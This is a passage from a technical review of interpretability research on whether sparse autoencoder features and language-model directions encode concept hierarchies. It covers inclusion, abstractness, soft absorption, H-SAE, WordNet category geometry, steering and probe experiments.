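Both *SynthSAEBench* and Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy by inclusion alone. Grandien and colleagues treat inclusion as one of seven requirements for a concept hierarchy. They drew these requirements from research on taxonomies and semantic networks and from earlier work on SAEs, and scored six SAE designs trained on images against each one.

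### Seven requirements and their scores

Their example is a "tennis" feature with "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" as its children.

| Requirement | In the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature stands for something people can recognise | Average similarity between the images that activate the feature, with more weight on strong firings |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "racket" | Share of links in which the parent's images are less alike than the child's |
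| Sibling similarity | "Racket" and "serve" are related to each other | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires wherever "racket" does | Inclusion of the child in the parent |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" usually fires at least as strongly as "serve" | Share of joint firings in which the parent is at least as strong as the child |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, a child usually fires too | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
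| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" is stronger where its children are stronger | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's, over images where any child fires |

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between an image encoder's vectors for two pictures, so the scores require no human labels. The abstractness score is based on the assumption that a general concept covers more varied pictures than a specific one. For example, photographs of animals differ from each other more than photographs of dogs do.

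An invented example shows how the activation scores can disagree. The numbers are the features' strengths on five images.

| Image | Tennis | Racket | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

"Tennis" fires wherever either child does, so activation implication is 1. Dominance is 0.5, because a child fires more strongly than "tennis" in images 3 and 4. A child fires on four of the five tennis images, so refinement frequency is 0.8. Over those four images, "tennis" gets weaker as its strongest child gets stronger, so the conditional correlation is −1.

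None of the seven requirements separates subtypes from other relations, so even perfect scores would not show that the children are kinds of the parent. Grandien and colleagues also count aspects of a concept, such as the racket in tennis, as its children, and a "racket" feature could meet all seven requirements. The pictures that activate it are more alike than tennis pictures in general, and it could fire only on tennis scenes, with a strength that rises and falls with that of the "tennis" feature.

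To check the scores for abstractness and sibling similarity, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet, a photo collection whose classes have a known hierarchy. They treated each class as a perfect detector of its own images. The child's images were more alike than the parent's on 94% of the parent-child links, so the abstractness score orders real categories well.

A correct order is much weaker evidence that one feature in a pair is really a subtype of the other. Like SLQS for words, the score compares how general two features are without checking whether they are related. It also can't distinguish a general feature from an incoherent one. A feature that fired on random pictures would have a very low average similarity, so it would count as highly abstract.

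### Six designs and how their graphs were built

The dictionaries have about 6,100 features each, and 64 of them fire on each image.

| Design | How it differs from an ordinary Top-k SAE |
|---|---|
| Top-k | This is the baseline |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | Smaller parts of the dictionary also have to reconstruct the input by themselves |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | The dictionary has to reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest features, then from 128, and so on up to all of them |
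| EWG-SAE | Separate groups of features have different sparsity penalties |
| Matching Pursuit | Features enter one at a time, each explaining what the earlier ones left over |
| H-SAE | Each parent has its own children, which can fire only when it does |

The version with nested sparsity comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The version with nested sizes is the one that reduced absorption in the first-letter tests.

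Grandien and colleagues trained these designs on whole-image vectors from three encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and Gemma-4 E2B is a small Google model that accepts both images and text. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build each graph and another 500,000 to score it. For Gemma-4, they used 50,000 to build each graph and 70,000 to score it.

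Only H-SAE comes with its own parent-child links. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues linked features using CFM's weighted inclusion score with a cutoff of 0.9. They left out features that fired on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images, then removed very small families and any parent with more than about 300 children.

A high score for activation implication is therefore partly guaranteed, since a pair with low inclusion never becomes a link. On new images from the same collection, a high score mostly shows that the original counts were stable. Real subtypes that miss the cutoff because of absorption are also left out of the graph, so they can't lower any of its scores. The other six scores are more informative about the quality of the links.

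Grandien and colleagues also built graphs with masked cosine similarity instead of inclusion, to see how much the results depended on this choice. Inclusion fell substantially, as expected, but dominance and correlation also fell, and the features in these graphs were slightly less coherent. Inclusion was therefore the better rule for building graphs, although the main differences between designs stayed the same.

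### Top-k and Matryoshka results

The table describes the CLIP graphs. Image similarity is the interpretability score, averaged over the features in each graph. Two random images have a similarity of about 0.4.

| Design | Features in the graph | Parents | Children per parent | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 0.616 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 0.455 |
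| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 0.598 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 0.530 |

The Top-k SAE has no mechanism for producing a hierarchy, yet about a third of its features were in the graph. It did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so the links usually ran from features with more varied pictures to features with more uniform ones. But its parent features often fired without any of their children, and parent and child activation strengths were poorly matched. EWG-SAE was no better than this baseline and often slightly worse.

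Nested sizes improved the activation scores but not the order of the concepts. The features in this graph were only slightly more coherent than random sets of images, and abstractness was near chance. Grandien and colleagues suggest that this design reduces absorption but limits joint firing to rather abstract features. A method that restores inclusion for first letters may therefore fail to arrange image features from general to specific.

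The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity performed best overall. More than half of its features were in its graph, which had several levels, while the other designs' graphs mostly had two. Its parent features also fired together with their child features more often. However, abstractness differed clearly only between the first two levels, and deeper links mostly joined similar features that often fired together.

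Some of these features may be near-duplicates. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap between two siblings as the number of images on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The average overlap was 0.320 for this design and 0.024 for the Top-k SAE. About 1,700 features, roughly half of the graph, had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. A parent with five children may therefore have fewer than five distinct subtypes, even if every link is correct.

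The DINOv2 graphs were smaller, but the differences between designs were similar. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how SAEs are trained rather than from the encoder.

### Angels, eggs and billiards

The choice of encoder affects which links appear. In one family from the CLIP graphs, "pool" is the parent of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A billiard table looks nothing like a swimming pool, but CLIP's training captions use the word "pool" for both. Geffet and Dagan ran into a similar problem with the different senses of "capital".

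The similarity scores do little to catch this mistake because they use the encoder's own vectors. If CLIP places billiards near swimming pools, the two will look like reasonable siblings. Billiards could also pass the abstractness test, since pictures of billiards resemble each other more than pictures of everything called a pool do.

Another family has "birds" at the top and "chickens" below it, with hens, roosters and eggs as children of "chickens". Hens and roosters are kinds of chicken, but an egg is not. The "birds" feature also has a child for angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. If the parent actually detects winged, feathered figures, angels do fall under it and only the label "birds" is wrong, but inclusion doesn't show whether the parent detects those figures or just birds.

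Other parent-child links seem to come from things appearing in the same scenes. A feature automatically labeled "asheville" fires mainly on birds in flight against an open sky, and its children cover the moon, plants and birds. Grandien and colleagues attribute these links to spurious co-occurrence. These dictionaries represent each image with a single vector, so they can't count by patch, which helps CFM avoid such links.

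### Soft absorption

Besides the absorption seen with first letters, Grandien and colleagues found a soft form of absorption, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The invented tennis example shows this pattern. The inclusion test misses it because, with a threshold of zero, a strength of 2 counts the same as a strength of 6.

The average conditional correlation was positive for every design, but every design also had many families with a negative correlation. This was true even of the Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce the hard form. Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing both forms may require giving up strict limits on the number of active features. They think a less sparse dictionary with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without that consistency.

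Soft absorption makes the inclusion test less reliable because the parent is weakest on the clearest examples of the child. In the tennis example, raising the parent's threshold from 0 to 3.5 would remove images 3 and 4, where the racket and the serve are strongest, so inclusion would fall from 1 to 0.5 for both children.

A correlation can also be low without absorption. A close-up of a racket is strong evidence for a racket but weak evidence for tennis, because the racket might be for squash. Grandien and colleagues accept such exceptions for individual images and expect the requirement to hold on average. But if a collection contained many product photographs of rackets, the average could be low too, and we couldn't tell from the scores whether this was the reason or a child had suppressed its parent.

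### Forced inclusion in H-SAE

H-SAE provides the clearest test of whether inclusion alone produces a meaningful hierarchy. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases the design on earlier evidence about how language models represent categories. In that account, a model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a further direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each parent in an H-SAE therefore has its own small SAE, which activates one child when the parent fires, and no child can fire otherwise.

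The version that Grandien and colleagues trained has 361 parents with 16 children each, or 5,776 links. Its architecture makes inclusion complete on every link and refinement frequency high, because an active parent comes with an active child.

The abstractness score was near zero, whereas random scores for parents and children would give 0.5. On nearly every link, the child's images were more varied than the parent's. Conditional correlation was also poor, so forcing the features to fire together did not remove soft absorption.

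Most of the children had no clear meaning, so a score near zero doesn't show that the hierarchy is upside down, with specific parents and general children. The images that activated the children were about as varied as random images, while the parents were somewhat coherent, so the parents came out as more specific. In one example, the parent responds to environmental scenes and pollution, and in another, to kitchens and living rooms. In both, the children have no clear connection to the parent, and the top images for one child share no visible concept.

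This is stronger evidence than the Tree SAE examples from GPT-2, where it was unclear whether the architecture had assigned the unrelated children to their parents. In H-SAE, the architecture determines every link, and the score covers all of them rather than a few selected cases. Complete inclusion was not enough to give the children meanings related to their parents' meanings.

The result is weaker evidence about H-SAE as a design, because the parents in this version fired unusually often. About 32 of the 361 parents fire on each image, so an average parent fires on about 9% of images. In the largest version that Muchane and colleagues trained, 32 of about 16,000 parents fire on each token, or 0.2%. Few photographs are likely to belong to 32 of 361 broad categories, so the parents may have had to act as general building blocks. Their children would then have had no coherent category to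 divide. A version with many more parents might do better on images.

Activation dominance can also be high without a meaningful order, as in the Matching Pursuit SAE. Its features fire together so rarely that the inclusion cutoff left its CLIP graph empty, but masked cosine similarity produced a graph with about 500 features. Average inclusion in that graph was 0.12. The parent was at least as strong as the child in 94% of joint firings, but the parent's images were more varied than the child's on only 3% of links.

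### Evidence for learned trees

Muchane and colleagues report much better results for H-SAE on language. They trained it on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAE reconstructed the vectors better than a Top-k SAE with the same number of top-level features, and it showed less first-letter absorption.

Another test measured whether each dictionary used the same features for the same content in different languages. It compared the eight strongest features on the last token of 1,000 English passages and their French, Spanish and German translations. For each pair of languages, it counted the features that appeared in only one of the two sets, from 0 if the sets were identical to 16 if they shared nothing. Between English and French, the count averaged 8.4 for H-SAE and 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. H-SAE also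 had the lower count for the other five language pairs.

These results support H-SAE as a way of reconstructing activations with less redundancy. They don't test whether the children are kinds of their parents. Reconstruction can improve simply because each parent has extra directions available, whatever those directions mean. For the hierarchy itself, Muchane and colleagues rely on selected examples:

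| Parent | Children | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Question words | "What", "where", "who" | Kind |
| Airports | US airports | Kind |
| Airports | Airport size | Property |
| Marriage | Divorce, engagement | Related events |
| Bay Area | Stanford | Place within a region |

The children in these examples are much easier to interpret than those in the image version, and some are real subtypes. But the architecture allows every child to fire only where its parent does, so this pattern can't show whether "divorce" is a subtype of "marriage" or related to it in some other way.

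*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains four SAEs, with 2,048 to 16,384 features, together on activations from Gemma-2-2B. Each feature below the top level can have one parent in the next smaller dictionary. Training periodically assigns each feature to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, but leaves the 20% with the weakest matches unassigned.

Two mechanisms then bring parents and children into agreement. One is a penalty on the difference between what a parent adds to the reconstruction and what its children add together:

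penalty = ‖parent's contribution − sum of the children's contributions‖²

The other mechanism randomly replaces the contributions of some parents with those of their children during training. The penalty encourages inclusion, but neither mechanism prevents a child from firing without its parent, so inclusion still has to be measured here.

This design also reduces the incentive for absorption between levels. Each level must reconstruct the activation separately, so a child in a larger dictionary usually can't fire in place of its parent. Features within one level can still absorb each other. On a first-letter benchmark where higher scores mean less absorption, the largest level scored 0.922, compared with 0.844 for an independently trained SAE of the same size. The smallest level had no advantage, scoring 0.983 against 0.988.

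To evaluate the links, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs and connected their features by the same similarity rule. The jointly trained version had higher inclusion than this baseline. They also predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did, and measured the mismatch with actual firings, counting both children that fire without the parent and parents that fire without a child. The mismatch was 21.3 for the full method and 29.7 without the penalty. The penalty encourages this agreement, so the improvement mainly shows that training worked as intended.

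In a separate test of meaning, Luo and colleagues gave a language model strongly activating examples for each feature in a pair and asked whether the two had a hierarchical relationship. The answer was yes more often for the jointly trained features than for the baseline. In one example, a feature for time has children for daily and longer timescales, with "today" and "tonight" further down. This test is better evidence than firing counts alone because the model compared the contents of the texts. However, the question was whether a pair had a "valid hierarchical conceptual relationship", so the model could reasonably accept a tennis racket under tennis, even though a racket is not a type of tennis.

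## WordNet families: tests that use directions and interventions

Most of the tests so far depend on when features fire. Cao and colleagues' reconstruction condition compares directions, but it still takes its target from a probe trained on firings. Other researchers start from WordNet categories and examine where a model represents them, or how its output changes when they push its activations towards one of them.

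### Animal, dog and cat as directions

A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. It gives each candidate next token a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of that token's output vector and the final activation vector. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the requirement that steering a model by adding an "animal" vector to its activation should make all animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats, since a vector that favoured dogs would be partly a "dog" vector.

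This requirement determines some of the angles between the vectors. Suppose, in three dimensions, that

animal = (2, 0, 0), dog = (2, 1, 0), cat = (2, 0, 1)

The differences dog − cat = (0, 1, −1) and dog − animal = (0, 1, 0) are both perpendicular to animal. Each child's vector is the parent vector plus a perpendicular part of its own. The relation is asymmetric, since swapping the roles of dog and animal gives (animal − dog) · dog = −1 instead of 0.

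Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, an earlier model than Gemma-2-2B. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories in WordNet with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. Each category includes the words of all its subcategories, so "dog" belongs to both mammals and animals. They whitened the space, rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, and then estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the remaining words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0.

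Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the logits of mammal words relative to reptile words by only −0.06. The change in each word's logit is the dot product of the added vector with that word's vector, whatever the text, so this is another measurement of the same geometry rather than a test of behaviour. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from the full word lists, including the words whose logits they then compared.

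### Where the right angles come from

The main test measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, as predicted. With a randomly chosen parent, it was far below 0, because subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a result that points away from that vector.

However, mere inclusion between word lists can produce the same result. Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, which turned each category into an arbitrary set of vectors but kept the sets nested. With the full lists, the right angles remained. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d, and that a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent has N words and the child has n of them, then

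parent · parent = d/N

child · parent = d/N

(child − parent) · parent = 0

A child category containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would pass the test with a parent category that contains the same words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The child vector's squared length is d/n, so the shorter list has the longer vector. Which category looks like the parent therefore depends on list length, much as it depended on firing frequency for features.

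To break the inclusion, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. By the same calculation, the cosine for a shuffled child with half its parent's words should fall to about −0.24. The cosines for the shuffled vectors were around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near 0. Nested word lists alone therefore can't explain the real result. The words in a category must also have enough in common that two samples give roughly the same vector. But they could be similar in this way without the category being a kind.

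They added these controls after criticism of an earlier version. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports similar right angles for joy and sadness, for nonsense categories, and for untrained output vectors after whitening. In reply, Park pointed out that the plot for joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, so opposites do not pass the test. Park agreed that set inclusion alone can produce the right angles.

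A later result strengthens the case for similarity. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often. In the curve they fitted, words one step apart co-occur about 1.8 times as often as chance, and words two steps apart about 1.2 times. They built artificial word vectors from this curve alone and ran the parent-child test on them, again with separate 70% samples. The cosines were close to 0, as in Gemma, and shuffled parents again gave clearly different values.

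Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "dog" occurs near "animal" as often as "animal" occurs near "dog". The artificial vectors therefore don't encode which word names the broader kind. They do reflect taxonomy, because Nava and Wyart took the distances between words and the category lists from WordNet. But their result shows that a model could pass the test by learning which words appear together. Word frequency alone would not be enough to pass, because the calculation divides out each word's overall frequency.

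The geometry may also fail to appear when researchers estimate categories from texts instead of word lists. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park and colleagues' method to 32 mathematical structures in two models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. The cosine that should be 0 was −0.67 to −0.68 for a concept and its parent, and −0.70 for random unrelated concepts. If the vectors have equal length, parent and child had a cosine of only about 0.1 with each other, which makes them nearly as unrelated as random concepts. A measure of containment based on the same vectors had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.57, which is about chance. The results may differ because a WordNet parent's list contains its children's words, while a text about rings in general need not be about fields, although every field is a ring.

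### Fruit, apple, banana and pear

Zhang's *HiPACE* uses "absorption" differently from the first-letter tests, to mean that concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. There may then be no separate child features to test for inclusion.

To work out when this happens, Zhang gives each child the family's shared direction plus a private part of length α. All these directions are perpendicular, and the shared one has length 1. Suppose that k children are active at once and that each firing costs λ. The dictionary has two simple options:

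| | Squared error | Cost of firings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per child | 0 | λk | λk |
| Parent feature only | α²k | λ | α²k + λ |

The parent alone is cheaper when λ(k − 1) exceeds α²k, so the boundary is

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

The boundary is 0.375 when α = 0.5 and three children are active. If only one child is active, as in a sentence that mentions apples but no other fruit, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss.

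On artificial data, the predicted boundary was within 5.3% of the observed one in all 30 settings. This check and the formula compare the same two losses, so the agreement mostly confirms the algebra. Trained Top-k SAEs are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted firing limit in 12 of 16 settings.

The first test on a real model failed. Zhang had committed in advance to measuring the share of a family's children that had the same strongest feature in a public SAE for Pythia-160M. The test required this share to fall as the estimated boundary rose, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41. Family size had distorted the measure, because any one feature is more likely to be the strongest for a large share of the children in a family of four than in a family of ten.

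Zhang then developed a second measure on 50 WordNet families. It is how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction, minus how well they match the children's directions on average. Zhang correlated this gap with the estimated boundary, controlling for family size. Zhang chose one version of the measure for layer 6 and another for layer 11, and fixed both before scoring 80 new families, of which 75 passed the filters at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. As a comparison, Zhang replaced each family's children with children from other families.

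| Stage | Layer | Families | Correlation | p against random siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 6 | 50 | −0.681 | 0.005 |
| Development | 11 | 50 | −0.933 | 0.005 |
| New families | 6 | 75 | −0.605 | 0.002 |
| New families | 11 | 41 | −0.914 | 0.002 |

The correlations barely weakened on new families, and the p-values are the lowest possible with 200 and 500 random draws. This is good evidence that the pattern holds beyond the first 50 families and does not arise from arbitrary groups of words.

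This test is weaker evidence about kinds. When family size is fixed, the estimated boundary depends only on how much the children differ from each other, so the test measures whether families with more similar members are closer to a single shared direction in the dictionary. A group such as "orchard", "harvest" and "juice" might behave the same way without being a family of kinds. Random siblings are too easy a comparison to rule this out, as random word pairs were for hypernyms. Zhang also notes that no comparison jointly matched the groups for token frequency, decoder length, depth in the hierarchy and similarity between the words.

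### Pushing the model towards a category

Interventions can show whether a direction affects what the model does. Zhang added family directions to the layer 6 activations and measured how much the logit of the correct parent word changed relative to those of other words.

| Change to the activations | Median shift in the parent's logit margin |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
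| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The effect was nearly symmetric and random directions had no real effect, which shows that the family directions affect the model's output. The effect is small, since a shift of 0.0523 raises the odds of the parent word over a competitor by about 5%. Removing the direction had even less effect, so the model may not rely on it much in ordinary use.

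The parent and child directions had the same effect, so the test doesn't distinguish parent from child. This is compatible with a hierarchy. In the example with dog and animal, the dog vector contains the whole animal vector, so adding either would raise the logit of "animal" equally. Their effects on the children should differ, because only adding "dog" would favour dogs over cats. Zhang instead proposes separating the parent and child directions before intervening. Until someone does this, the result applies to a family as a whole and doesn't show whether one feature in it is a subtype of another.

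Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, obtained larger effects with individual parents. They estimated a linear map from a child's activation in an earlier layer to its parent's activation in a later one, and used its inverse to find a direction for each parent. They tested the directions on parts of the hierarchy not used for fitting, such as Asia and Africa after training on other continents. They kept only cases where the model already identified the right parent.

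In four models, the method identified the correct parent in 74% to 84% of cases. Shuffling the parents within the same level of the hierarchy reduced accuracy to below 2%. If the method simply favored broad or common words, shuffling would have reduced accuracy much less, so frequency is an unlikely explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing one parent's direction with another's made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases. Random directions of equal size did so in 0.14% of cases.

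Similarity is harder to exclude. In one example, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but then chose fish instead of mammals for the next level. It also works for parts and wholes. Its location data consist of statements such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", and on cases that all four models knew, Llama 3.1 8B's results for places were comparable to those for organisms:

| | Correct parent found | Steering succeeded |
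|---|---|---|
| Locations (part of) | 70% | 65% |
| Organisms (kind of) | 75% | 53% |

Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a direct parent affects higher levels. After an edit that moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. But for edits meant to change all three levels, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the change passed upwards from the country, the country should have changed at least as often as the continent. The edits may instead have moved each place towards a broad group of similar places. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change passes up the hierarchy step by step.

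### Hypernyms and hyponyms in probes

We call the relation between "dog" and "animal" hypernymy or hyponymy, depending on which word we start from. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether models represent both directions equally well. They put 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, in neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They then trained linear probes to classify the relation from the activations of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

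In one test, they swapped the two words, which changed the correct label from hypernymy to hyponymy or the reverse. In another, they selected the SAE features with the largest weights in the probe (256 for Llama), then added them to unrelated pairs or removed them from related ones to see whether the probe's prediction changed. The table shows the results for Llama.

| | Hypernymy | Hyponymy |
|---|---|---|
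| Accuracy in the original order | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy after swapping the words | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Net share of unrelated pairs gaining the label | 69% | 75% |
| Share of related pairs losing the correct label | 35% | 41% |
| Standardised change in the probe's margin after removal | −0.18 | −0.94 |

Adding features worked about equally well for both relations, but removing them reduced the probe's margin much more for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is spread redundantly over many features, while hyponymy depends on a more compact set. The margins support this conclusion better than the labels do, since the label results of 35% and 41% are close. In the smaller models, the effects of adding and removing features were weak or unstable.

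Frequency could explain part of the asymmetry. The hypernym and hyponym examples were different pairs of words, so one set may have contained more common or more general words. A probe could use this cue regardless of word order, and the cue would then point to the wrong label when the words were swapped. Diera and Scherp balanced the parts of speech but do not report matching the pairs for frequency. Word order must still have mattered in Llama, because a probe that ignored it would have misclassified most of the swapped pairs.

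The interventions are also less direct than Zhang's, because Diera and Scherp measured the effect on the probe's answer, not on the model's output, and they had chosen the features for their influence on that same probe. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the selected ones carry information about the relation. But a feature that helps to recognise a hypernym pair in a sentence is neither a "dog" feature nor an "animal" feature, so it doesn't show that one is a subtype of the other.

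### If birds are daxable, are penguins?

A model that treats penguins as birds should extend new facts about birds to penguins. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested this by asking four models about invented properties, such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. They used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and the same number of pairs of a category and a non-member.

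Half of the non-members were chosen to be similar to the category, which makes the test harder than one that uses random siblings. One of the two similarity measures is based on people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, and it rates bees as closer to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). The other is based on word use, and it rates a headlight as closer to vehicles (0.82) than a hot-air balloon is (0.59). At least some of the difficult non-members were therefore parts of category members.

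With non-members chosen by the odd-one-out measure, the models answered 79% to 85% of pairs correctly. They usually extended the property to members, even dissimilar ones, and mostly did not extend it to similar non-members. But a yes answer was also more likely for more similar pairs, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.68. The frequency of the category word can't explain the correct answers, because each category appeared with equal numbers of members and non-members. The frequency of the other word in the pair might still have influenced them.

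Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that represents whether the second thing is a kind of the first. They trained a method to find a subspace whose values could be copied from one question to another. For example, copying the values from a question about birds and robins to one about birds and orchids should change the answer from no to yes. They tested the subspace only on difficult pairs, in which members were unlike their category and non-members resembled it.

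| Similarity measure | All types of pair | Difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out judgements | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Word use | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

Each score is the share of copies that had the intended effect, measured at the best position in each model. A subspace that carried only similarity would have given the wrong answer on most of the difficult pairs, so these scores suggest that the models also represent category membership. The drop shows that membership and similarity are mixed, and its size depends on how we measure similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models. A direction that affects how a model reasons about a category may therefore also respond to things that only resemble its members.
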